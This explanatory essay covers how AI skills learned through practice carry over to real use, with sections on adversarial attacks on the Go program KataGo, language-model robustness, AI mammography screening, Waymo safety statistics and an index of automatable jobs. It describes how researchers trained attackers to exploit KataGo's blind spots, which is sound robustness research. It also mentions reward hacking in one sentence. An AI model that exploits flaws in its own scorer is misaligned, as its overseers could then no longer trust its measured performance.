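Practice on real objects is slow, but many robots can practice at once. A robot that folded a shirt every two minutes around the clock would make about 260,000 attempts a year, and 170 such robots would make about 44 million, as many as the games of chess AlphaZero played in training. Developers could pool the results, as they do with copies of a program. But this practice would help with other chores only if the skill carried over.

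Factory tasks vary widely in how well they suit practice. A robot that pushes identical plugs into identical sockets can repeat the task all day, and an electrical test can check every attempt. Sorting mixed waste or repairing old appliances is harder to practice, because each object may be new to the robot, which may get only one chance to handle it correctly.

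## Searching for weak spots in a system that beats people

When MinChan Kim beat a faster drone in January 2026, the drone's weakness was easy to see because it crashed. Weak spots are harder to see in a program that almost never loses, so researchers have to look for them deliberately. The best-known search targeted KataGo, a free Go program that learned mainly through self-play and is far stronger than professionals in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker solely to beat KataGo. It won 97% of its games against KataGo, even though a novice can beat the attacker.

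### Training the attacker

The attacker learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's replies. Anyone who can run a copy of the program can do this without seeing its parameters.

A random network would have lost every game against the full KataGo program, so Wang and colleagues started it against an early version that didn't search, then moved it on to later versions and more search.

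The first attacker Wang and colleagues trained exploited a rule. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this attacker tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points. After about 20 days of training on one graphics processor, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing when that could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played against the patched program. But when they trained a new attacker against this version, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training, it found a much deeper weakness.

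### The circular group

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker begins with a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker encloses the ring from outside until it can capture the whole ring at once. KataGo could easily save the ring, for instance by capturing the small group inside it first, but it typically forecasts a win with over 99% confidence until just before it loses the ring.

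More search helps only a little. A search step in this table is one of the simulations that such programs run before each move:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best people. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion steps for each of five positions from games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move every time.

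The attacker won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, which by the Elo formula should make it about 620 rating points stronger. But one of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the attacker in two games, by scores of 36.5 and 65.5 points. The attacker also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and reached only a novice's rank. Giving each player a single rating can't account for these results, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the attacker.

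Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the same server, a customised KataGo. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

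Ordinary good play achieves far less than searching for weak spots. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against KataGo by two games to one. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he received two extra stones, a lead of about 18.5 points, and had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin avoided fights, protected his lead and won that game by 11.5 points. Few people had expected him to win the match even with the two stones. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits this handicap.

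### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with a ring, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences, and trained new attackers against each. The table gives the share of games that the attacker won:

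| Program | Defence | At 4,096 steps | At 65,536 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months of practice with rings | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 12 months of practice with rings | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 17 months of practice with rings | 75% | 56% |
| Retrained copy of KataGo, 2022 | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| New program | Different type of network | – | 78% |

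KataGo's weakness survived 17 months of practice with rings. The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that this practice made KataGo easier to beat, because each version faced an attacker trained against that version.

In each of the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. KataGo usually learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time. Then the next attacker won again by building a slightly different ring, such as one with a smaller group inside it. People hardly notice such differences and can defend against all these rings equally well. The training also seems to have weakened KataGo's general play, because the final version lost 66% of its games against the undefended program it started from.

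One possible explanation for the weakness is that KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods and might fail to detect a large ring. A transformer can compare distant points directly. To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer through self-play until it played about as well as top professionals, but an attacker still beat it with rings.

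A network that mixed the two types did better, but in an easier test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a convolutional network and a mixed network play the original attacker from positions that already contained a ring. The attacker beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%. But the researchers didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and in the other tests training one was usually enough to break a defence.

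KataGo has weaknesses besides rings. Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo then needed to recapture one stone, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevented it. This attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

In May 2024, KataGo's training site announced a larger type of network that should be much stronger. Tseng and colleagues attacked the previous type, so their results don't show how well the newer networks would resist similar attacks.

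### Why practice missed the rings

KataGo's developer explains the weakness in the comments on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*. Programs that play against themselves rarely produce large rings, so the network sees too few examples to learn how to judge them, and what it learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough. Rings also vary widely in size, in the group inside and in the number of empty points around them, and an attacker needs to find only one kind that KataGo misjudges.

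The early passing trick supports the view that the problem is a lack of practice. KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% just before it passed, but the true figure was 1.2%. The attacker's network, which had practised in such games, predicted the results almost perfectly.

Self-play doesn't fully explain the weakness. The two networks that Ju and colleagues tested had learned from a million human games, and the convolutional one still lost 70% of the time. Strong human players probably don't create many large rings either, so any training on normal games may leave the same gap. After nine rounds of attacks, a lack of examples is also a less convincing explanation. A beginner can learn the defence from one short explanation, while KataGo had to practise it separately for each kind of ring.

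### Average and worst case

A program's overall win rate depends on who plays against it:

overall win rate = (1 − q) · w + q · v

Here q is the share of opponents who use an attack, w is the program's win rate against everyone else, and v is its win rate against attackers. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of ordinary games and 35% against an attacker, as the December 2023 version did at 4,096 steps. If one opponent in ten attacks, it wins 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 35%, or about 93%, of its games. The overall win rate is still high, but attackers cause about 65 of the 66 losses in every thousand games. They would cause half the losses even if only one opponent in 650 attacked.

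The share of attackers, q, can also change. If people played for money, news of the method would spread, and everyone who wanted to win would use it. The system wins 67% of its games when q is one half and 35% when q is 1. A test against ordinary opponents would not show this drop because it measures only w.

It is unclear how far the result extends beyond Go. The attacker beat two other Go programs it had never played, but only in 6.1% and 3.5% of games. Wang and colleagues suggest that regret minimisation, the method behind the best poker programs, or training in a league might leave fewer weaknesses than plain self-play. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, held up well against a champion who could study it between games. This is encouraging, but human study is a weak test, since KataGo came out in 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its weakness with rings until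 they trained an attacker.

Such searches take a lot of computing. In the nine rounds run by Tseng and colleagues, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing and doesn't train an attacker to find the situations a program handles badly.

### Small changes to a problem

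Language models have similar weak spots. A model may solve a school mathematics problem but fail when someone rewrites it without changing the answer. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) looks at problems that a model always gets right and measures how far its accuracy falls when they have new wording, different names, typing errors or distracting information. The model's success on a problem counts as robust if the largest fall is at most 10 percentage points, and as spurious if it is at least 25. Suppose a model scores 100%, 100%, 95%, 100% and 60% on five rewrites of a problem. Its success counts as spurious because the largest fall is 40 points, even though the average fall is only 9.

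Some tests count only the answers that go from right to wrong when a problem is changed. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of problems that differ only in names or in number formats, such as "$5" and "5 dollars", and counts the pairs in which a model gets the original right and the variant wrong. A model that got a random tenth of all problems wrong would do this in 9% of pairs, even if the changes made nothing harder. The count therefore means little until one subtracts the pairs in which the model gets the original wrong and the variant right.

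Errors in intermediate steps can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested this by planting errors partway through solutions and having models continue from there. Wrong calculations lowered accuracy by 18% on average, but by 56% for Gemma 3 4B and 58% for Ministral 3B, both very small models. The paper contrasts Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, with GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model that carried the wrong number through to the answer without flagging it. Irrelevant information can also mislead stronger models. In an example from *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), OpenAI's o3 tried to use numbers that had nothing to do with the problem.

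The gap with people has closed most clearly in perception, as the earlier tests with noisy speech and distorted photos showed. The evidence is weaker for mathematics because these studies mostly used small or older models. The strongest models of late 2026 can prove famous theorems, so changing the names in a school problem is unlikely to cause them many errors. But KataGo also looked unbeatable until somebody deliberately searched for a position it would misplay, and random changes to a problem are a much weaker test than that kind of search.

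### People have weak spots too

People also have habits that an opponent can exploit. Backgammon experts played an inferior opening move for 30 years, and many capturing races in Go are hard even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. The attacker could play a frozen copy of KataGo any number of times, an advantage nobody has against a person. Someone who could play a million games against a frozen copy of Lee Sedol might well find a trick that always worked.

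Tseng and colleagues propose calling a system human-robust if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could take over and reliably get a much better result. KataGo doesn't meet this standard, because an amateur who took over would almost always save the ring of stones. A program could meet the standard and still have weaknesses that people share.

People and programs differ more in how they respond once someone has found the trick. A professional who lost a large ring of stones to it would work out why and avoid it in the next game, but the trick keeps working against KataGo until its developers retrain it.

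Whether this matters depends on how people use the system. A Go player who wants a training partner loses nothing if KataGo misjudges a position that never comes up. But in fraud detection, criminals look for whatever the software misses and then repeat it. Similarly, a model in training can find and exploit flaws in the program that scores its attempts, which is called reward hacking. Even without an opponent, a rare failure such as a wrong drug dose can outweigh many successes if it is severe enough. In formal mathematics, a model's weak spots waste little more than computing time, because the proof checker rejects its failed attempts.

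## Checking whether a test score carries over to the job

A system that passes every test can still do badly on the job, because the cases there may be different, rarer or mixed up with untested tasks. Radiology and driving are good fields in which to check for this problem, because people learn both largely by repetition, developers have promised for at least ten years to surpass people at both, and results from real patients and real streets are now available.

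### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) compared a Google program with six radiologists on 500 mammograms (breast X-rays). The program identified which women had cancer more accurately than any of the radiologists.

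Radiologists are still in demand. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that US hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that his prediction had been only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

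Programs have also received only narrow approval to work without a doctor. ChestLink, which received European approval in 2022, can report on a chest X-ray by itself only if it finds nothing wrong. A radiologist reads the rest.

### New hospitals and rare cancers

A program can do well at the hospitals that supplied its training images and worse elsewhere. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, the network ranked the sick patient higher 93% of the time on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 82% of the time on X-rays from a third. About 34% of the X-rays from one of the training hospitals showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the other, and a network could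 tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly. Recognising the hospital was therefore a useful shortcut in training, but it didn't help with X-rays from other hospitals.

Rarity causes a different problem, which appears even if the program works equally well everywhere. Two numbers describe a screening test. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer for whom it raises an alarm, and specificity is the share of healthy women for whom it doesn't. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common cancer is:

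correct alarms = s · p / (s · p + (1 − c) · (1 − p))

Here, s is sensitivity, c is specificity and p is the share of women who have cancer. The table applies the formula to 1,000 women.

| | Women with cancer | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, half with cancer, s and c both 90% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Screening, s and c both 90% | 5 | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% |
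| Screening, s 80.5%, c 98.5% | 5 | 4.0 | 14.9 | 21% |

The same program is right nine times out of ten in the test, but only about one in 23 of its alarms in the clinic is correct. Reader studies usually include a much higher proportion of cancers than screening does, since otherwise each radiologist would have to read thousands of normal scans. A few points of specificity matter more in screening than they seem to. With the last row's figures, screening misses slightly more cancers than with the second row's, but sends about 85 fewer healthy women per thousand for further tests.

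### The MASAI trial

The best evidence from working clinics comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) gives the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard.

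In the other group, a commercial program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman is told her screening was clear and before her next screening. Counting them takes two years, but the count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the original image.

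| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its goal. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance, but the gain in sensitivity is less likely to be.

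Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI while doing 44% less reading. The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have harmed the woman. Two years of follow-up isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

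In MASAI, which tested one program in one country, a good test score carried over to the job. At least one radiologist looked at every scan, so the trial supports replacing the second reader for most women, but it did not test replacing both readers.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the largest comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

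| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The ranges are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes (about 3, 80 and 183), treating the human rate as exact. The first range is wide because Waymo had only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. An earlier, peer-reviewed analysis by the company, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. Its clearest result was for collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower than for human drivers, with an interval of 87 to 99%.

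The human baseline comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74% without that adjustment, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction.

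An independent check found a smaller advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, looked only at crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below the human rate over about 50 million miles. That estimate is based on 64 crashes, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 59 to 75%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's own figure is 90% lower. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but they differ enough that a single number for how much safer the cars are would be misleading.

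### What the comparison leaves out

Robotaxis drive empty much of the time, so some of their crashes have no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal crash reports from several companies and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car. Among crashes serious enough for the comparison, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. Counting only occupied robotaxis raises the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo's best reply is that airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes did, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

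The average human driver is also a low standard, since it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. It cites insurance data covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years. Comparing its cars with newer ones partly answers the complaint that the human figures include old cars with poor safety equipment.

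*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects several other objections. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, wants experiments that control for weather and road conditions, and notes that Waymo chooses which information to share. Missy Cummings of George Mason University points to the remote staff who advise the cars. If the staff prevent crashes, the safety record reflects the combined performance of the cars and staff, much as MASAI's results reflect that of the program and the radiologists.

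Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own errors were mostly bad stops. In one case, a routing error sent a car onto a freeway it wasn't equipped for, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Over two minutes later, a driver swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet off the road. Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so it excludes this one. The rule is fair in that police data on human drivers work the same way, but it leaves out the kind of harm that overcautious cars are likely to cause.

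### How many miles without a death

None of these figures settles whether robotaxis kill fewer people. A simple calculation called the rule of three gives the distance they would need to drive. If a car is as deadly as human drivers, with a rate of λ deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in m miles is

e^(−λm)

At a rate of λ deaths per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a death falls to 5% when λm is about 3. So if a fleet drives 3/λ miles without a death, we can be about 95% confident that its rate is lower than λ. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) that 1.10 people died per 100 million miles in 2025. To show with that confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet would have to drive 3/1.10 × 100 million miles, or about 273 million, without a death.

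Waymo had almost reached that distance in June 2026, but not without a death. Zipper reports two fatal crashes in its first 127 million miles, though Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either. Each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 273 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

Even a self-driving fleet that was twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving its first 273 million miles without a death. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles.

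A small sample can also make a system look worse than it is. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated a higher death rate than that of American drivers from two deaths in 127 million driverless miles. But two deaths over that distance are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 525 million.

The national rate includes fast rural roads, where more people die, so a city taxi can beat it too easily. On the other hand, the national rate counts a death once even if two cars collided, whereas a company's record counts every fatal crash that one of its cars was in, whoever caused it. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)). When the total is two or three, counting such a death against the robotaxi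 can change whether it beats the national rate.

### Why rare events defeat repetition

Rare events are hard to learn from, as well as hard to measure, because they provide so few examples. If a situation comes up once in 10 million miles and a system needs 100 examples to learn it, collecting them takes a billion miles, nearly four times as many as Waymo had driven by June 2026. A person who drives 600,000 miles in a lifetime will probably never meet that situation. People who do meet it rely on what they know from outside driving, for example that a police officer with a drawn gun wants everyone to stay away. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which driverless cars crash or hand over control are routine for a human driver.

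On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, treating them as four-way stops. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that some cars waited in the road and added to the jams. Smaller failures had never exposed this problem. The 7,000 crossings also amount to only one observation of how a whole fleet behaves in a blackout. Calculations such as the rule of three assume that failures are independent, which is unsafe when every car runs the same software and faces the same blackout.

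Developers can test software on rare events in a simulator. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But records of human crashes include only the mistakes people make. A person wouldn't stop on a freeway because the route had left the area covered by a software permission, so the records contained no such crash to reconstruct.

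One correction is not always enough. The Austin school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. Waymo said it had installed a fix in every affected car by mid-November 2025, but Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after that, and that the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars in November 2026. Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026) reports that in June the company had recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis that could drive past ramp closures into construction sites.

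### The macrophage argument

In most jobs the unusual cases are less dangerous than in driving, but there are many more kinds of them. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a dinner with a biologist who thought it would be a long time before AI could do her job. Part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the dinner replied that classifying images was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that".

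Patel agrees with the researcher about the skill but not about the job. How the slides look depends on how the laboratory prepares them, so an AI would need new training for another laboratory, and again for the biologist's next small task. He thinks people are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each of the hundred judgements they make in a day.

This can make automation a poor investment even when it works. Suppose collecting slides, labelling them and testing a classifier costs $10,000, and the biologist spends 20 hours a year on this judgement at $60 an hour. The classifier would take more than eight years to pay for itself, and the laboratory may change its stain before then. In mammography, by contrast, millions of women have nearly the same examination, so the cost of one program can be spread over all of them.

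Even if a general model needs no separate training, as the usual reply claims, the biologist would have to check its answers for long enough to trust it, and again after each change in the laboratory. On this view, a laboratory could give the model a page of instructions and a few labelled slides, correct its first mistakes and let it carry on, as with a new assistant. The argument has become stronger since Patel wrote, because the best models now solve unfamiliar puzzles within a session in fewer moves than people take. But those puzzles give an immediate result after each move, unlike the biologist's slides.

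Patel expects models to learn on the job gradually. In December 2025 he predicted a first version of this ability within a year and thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He also reports the argument that training a common skill once, for all users, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it at work. He accepts this for common tools such as web browsers and command-line terminals, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. Nobody has measured that share well, and it probably varies a lot between jobs.

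### What causes the delay

Patel says that blaming AI's slow adoption on the time new technology takes to spread is an excuse. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants manage to join the economy at once. The argument is that firms would hire AI just as fast if it could do the work. This is persuasive for much office work but fails for medicine, where a fully trained foreign doctor usually has to repeat years of hospital training before practising in the United States. The authorities want proof of the doctor's ability, even when it isn't in doubt.

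**Missing proof** also delays the use of machines, and a more capable model doesn't solve this. The MASAI trial took almost five years from enrolling the first woman to the final result, and by then the program it tested was years old. Koopman thinks robotaxi companies should restart their mileage count after every major software update, since an update can make a car more dangerous. If this rule were applied strictly, a company that kept improving its software would never collect enough miles to prove anything about deaths. A reasonable compromise is to let old miles count for less, but there is no agreed way to do it.

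**Missing ability** explains the school bus cases, where the cars broke a rule that every licensed driver knows. If Patel is right, it also explains most of the biologist's day. You can recognize it when the system fails even though people let it try.

**Liability** can keep a system out of use even after it has been proven to work. When a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient sues one doctor or hospital, but a program used in a thousand hospitals could repeat the same mistake in all of them, and its maker would face all the claims. Even one case can be expensive. In October 2023, another driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise paid a settlement of roughly $10 million, a regulator fined it for not being fully truthful about the accident, and its owner, General Motors, closed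 it in December 2024.

**Tasks outside the test** remain even when AI can do the tested one. Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist*, found that radiologists at three Canadian hospitals spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI cut that part by 44%, as it cut screen reading in MASAI, it would free about 16% of their working week. For driverless taxis, one such task is recovering the car after a crash. Jang's data include 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, although the driverless car was usually the one standing still. Often it wasn't badly damaged but couldn't resume driving by itself, and there was nobody inside to drive it.

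## Ranking occupations by how well their tasks can be practised

An occupation's exposure depends on all its tasks, including those that no test covers. To compare hundreds of occupations, economists estimate how far AI could do each task and average the results. The ranking depends heavily on what they ask about each task.

### From routine tasks to time saved

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, meaning those that follow rules a programmer can write down. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne relied on experts' guesses about whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations, and used a statistical model to extend them to about 700. Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell then asked which tasks suit machine learning, such as those with well-defined inputs and outputs and clear feedback.

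The most cited exposure measure of the chatbot era comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. As Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink explain in *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026), it rates tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take without lowering the quality. In its best-known version, called β, a task scores 1 if a model can achieve this by itself, 0.5 if the model needs extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with one task of each kind, all equally important, scores 0.5.

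A tool that saves time on a task today may never learn to do it alone. A language model can halve the time an editor spends on a chapter, but no program can measure whether the edited chapter is good. A chatbot saves a power plant operator hardly any time because the work involves little text, yet instruments show almost at once whether the operator's decision was right.

### An index of what AI could practise

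Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink therefore asked how feasible it would be to build a practice environment for each task, using methods that exist now or could plausibly exist within five years. They took the tasks from O*NET, an American database that lists 17,951 tasks across 894 occupations, and used Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, to score them.

The model first checks whether each task requires a body and gives a zero to those that do, which were 43.9% of the scored tasks. It then scores each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, most of which restate conditions from Wei's and Karpathy's lists.

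| Dimension | A task scores high if | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | a program can check the result | 5.2 |
| Simulability | software can copy the setting cheaply | 5.6 |
| Observability | all the relevant information is in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | each case is much like the last | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5.4 |
| Feedback | signals about performance are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
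| Tool access | a program can do the work through commands, without a screen and mouse | 6.6 |
| Tangibility | the work leaves something that a grader can inspect | 6.6 |

The most common obstacles are therefore that cases vary too much and that results are hard to check. If S is a task's average over the eight dimensions, its score is

task score = (S − 1) / 9 × 100

A task that averages 8 scores 7/9 × 100, or 77.8. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance, which O\*NET rates from 1 to 5. For example, an occupation might have only two tasks: the one that scored 77.8, with an importance of 4, and a physical one that scored 0, with an importance of 2. Its score would be (4 × 77.8 + 2 × 0) / 6, or 51.9.

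The model takes the occupation into account as well as the task. A legal secretary, who mostly follows templates, can practise drafting letters more easily than a chief executive, whose letters may decide a negotiation.

### The highest and lowest scores

Data entry keyers rank first with a score of 76.1, followed by proofreaders (75.5), payroll clerks (75.2) and order clerks (74.3). Travel agents, tax preparers and insurance claims clerks are also in the top ten. Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers, stonemasons and housekeepers. Among broad groups, computing and mathematics occupations average 56.1, office support 53.2 and construction 7.6.

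Tax preparers score 70.9, although Patel was unsure whether AI could handle the whole job by 2028. Both judgements could be right, because an index that scores tasks one at a time can't measure how hard it is to combine them.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also matched their scores to 94.5 million jobs listed in online professional profiles. Exposure rises from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of jobs to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39.0 in the highest-paid. By seniority, it rises from 37.0 for entry-level jobs to 42.9 for mid-level jobs, then falls to 34.2 for executives. Once they accounted for seniority, pay had no clear relationship with exposure. Office workers are overrepresented in online profiles, so the figures for the lowest-paid jobs are less reliable.

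### Jobs that the older measures miss

Across all 894 occupations, the new index and β have a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is mostly because both give low scores to physical jobs, such as dishwashing, where AI can't do much. Among tasks that pass the gate, the correlation falls to 0.38, or to −0.10 if people rather than GPT-4 judge how much time a model would save. The two measures therefore rank occupations within office and knowledge work quite differently.

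Some occupations score above the median on β but below it on the new index. Microbiologists do because much of their work is physical, and musicians and chief executives do because their work is hard to simulate and it is hard to agree on what counts as success. Other occupations, including power plant operators, railroad conductors and air traffic controllers, score below the median on β but above it on the new index. Their work is well suited to practice because they monitor and control systems that respond quickly and record the result. This second group accounts for about 3% of the jobs in the data and pays about $76,000 on average, compared with $94,000 for all jobs.

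Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink think these workers face a clear risk of automation that current policy overlooks. They are probably right about routine work, because a simulator can generate any number of ordinary shifts and check whether two aircraft came too close. But controllers and plant operators also handle emergencies, which are rare and hard to simulate accurately. Regulators will want proof that a machine can handle them too, and collecting it may take a long time, as it has for driverless cars.

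The same group also includes mental health counsellors and marriage therapists, although the paper uses psychotherapy as its example of work whose results experts dispute. They qualify because so many physical occupations score close to zero that the median is only about 29, and the counsellors score just 5 to 7 points above it. An occupation can therefore have "high" exposure by this definition even if most of its work would be hard to practise.

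### How far to trust the ranking

Different language models can score the same task differently. When Yin and colleagues had three models apply Eloundou's instructions, the models gave the same score on only 57 to 73% of the tasks. The new index is much more consistent. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, and the occupation scores from any two of the three models had a correlation of at least 0.965, so the ranking is unlikely to be an artifact of one model. But all three models were trained on similar text, so they may share errors about what, for example, a railroad conductor does.

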